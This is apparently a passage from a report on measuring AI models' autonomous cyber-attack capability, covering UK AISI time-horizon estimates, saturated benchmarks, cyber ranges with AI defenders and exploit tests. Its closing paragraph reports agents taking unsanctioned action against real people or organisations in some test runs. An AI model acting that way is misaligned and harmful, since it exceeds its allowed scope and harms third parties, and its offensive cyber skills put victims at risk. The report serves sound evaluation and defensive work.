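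UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In its test setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. When any one model was left out, the revised estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

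The method can't produce a best estimate if a model solves every task, because a larger $h$ always fits the data better. By May 2026, models had nearly reached this point, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once the institute removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

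Results on six tasks are weak evidence of what a model can do beyond them. A model that can solve 80% of all tasks of this length would still solve all six about one time in four. Solving all six therefore doesn't show whether a model's 80% horizon is eight hours or several times that. The institute also had few human timings for these tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

AISI could produce estimates only because it kept the token limit. Without it, models succeeded too often for the calculation to work. A fixed limit also keeps results comparable over time, but it understates newer models the most, because they gain more from larger token limits than older models do. AISI later reported that raising the limits changes both how capable the best models appear and how fast they appear to improve.

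Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the earlier trend. UK AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its test suite was no longer long enough to find out.

### How UK AISI's conclusions about risk changed

Until the end of 2025, UK AISI was cautious about what its scores meant for risk. The Trends Report showed steep improvement but stressed that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks.

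In April 2026, after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, UK AISI wrote that the model was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". AISI had not used its earlier scores to claim that a model could attack a particular kind of victim. The claim assumes that the attacker already has access to the network, and the ranges have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

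A range result supports such a conclusion better than a set of solved challenges does, because the model carried out the whole chain itself. But the network was built to be vulnerable, and no model test can measure how many real companies resemble it. The claim holds for companies with similar weaknesses, and the institute accordingly gave basic advice to install updates, control access and keep logs.

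In May, the institute warned of a growing potential for tangible risks for British organisations in the coming months. In July it reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, performed about as well on the separate tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, and was less than seven months behind on the ranges. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, the gap is roughly the time defenders have before a capability becomes available without safeguards.

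The institute warned that the gap might grow, because the comparison did not show whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a joint assessment consistent with this warning, the institute and CAISI, the US institute's successor, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

### Ranges with defenders

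UK AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the most capable models, and it planned ranges with active monitoring, protective software and people or programs that respond to attacks in progress. At RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now probably need active defenders, since models have outgrown the simpler settings. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the result depends on how good the defenders are.

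When an agent faces a skilled defender, its score depends on the defender as much as on the agent, which makes it hard to compare models over the years. One way to hold the defence constant is to use a second AI agent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) did this in two exercises, one of them a simulated technology company with about 20 machines in seven network segments, where an earlier intruder had left traces. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker, and AI defenders, including Opus 4.6, tried to stop it. In some setups the defender kept the attacker from capturing any flags. This suggests that scores from undefended ranges could fall a lot if a defender were added, but two scenarios are too few to say by how much. A fixed AI defender would also become outdated as models improve.

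Access is another problem with ranges. The Last Ones belongs to UK AISI, so outsiders can't rerun it. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an open alternative with two parts. The first has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and the agent must find a way in. The second has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent starts with a foothold and tries to extend it. Some networks include protective software or decoy machines that reveal an intruder.

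The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. Liu and colleagues also ran versions of the tasks with hints, to separate the difficulty of finding a weakness from that of exploiting it. In the web tasks, the hints might include which pages were vulnerable and what kind of flaw each had. With hints, GPT-5.5 solved 33.0% of the web tasks and 46.3% of the network tasks. Finding weaknesses is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-5.5 still failed two-thirds of the web tasks with hints.

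The same model had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which would be hard to guess from these scores. The network tasks sometimes include defences, and the budgets and scaffolds differ. Liu and colleagues found that agents missed hidden parts of applications, varied a lot between runs and fell for the decoys. The agents also found real flaws that nobody had planted, which a benchmark with a fixed list of answers would not credit. One was a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

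### Exploit development, whole scenarios and real software

CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym use known flaws in real software, which makes them more realistic than competition puzzles. But they begin with the flaw, so a model doesn't have to find its way through a network. They also vary greatly in how much room they leave for higher scores. GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum on ExploitBench but failed more than half of ExploitGym.

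Irregular focuses on sequences of steps. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* says that many benchmarks for separate cyber tasks are starting to saturate, so the company extended SOLVE, the difficulty score Anthropic had used for single challenges, to cover whole operations. Irregular's scenarios record what each step requires and what depends on it, so testers can see where a model went wrong. Its *CyScenarioBench* argues that single-task tests hide a model's failures to combine tasks and "therefore underestimate operational risk". The first claim is well supported, for example by Claude's failures in UK AISI's 2024 tests, but the conclusion seems backwards. A test that hides failures makes a model look more capable than it is, so it would normally overstate the risk.

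David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025 the company considered the benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has an interest in the claim, and it had added its own training and human expertise to the agents. The claim is too strong for ordinary models, as the scores on ExploitGym and Liu and colleagues' ranges show. Slater argued more convincingly that the benchmarks cover only basic abilities, and that future ones should measure how much effort and money a long attack takes. In 2025, Google's researchers had made a similar case for measuring costs.

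OpenAI and Anthropic had already turned to tests on real software for their strongest claims about Astra and Opus 4.6. UK AISI also plans to track how well AI-assisted searches find flaws in real systems.

In 2026, models also acted on real systems outside their cyber tests, a risk that question sets do not pose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.
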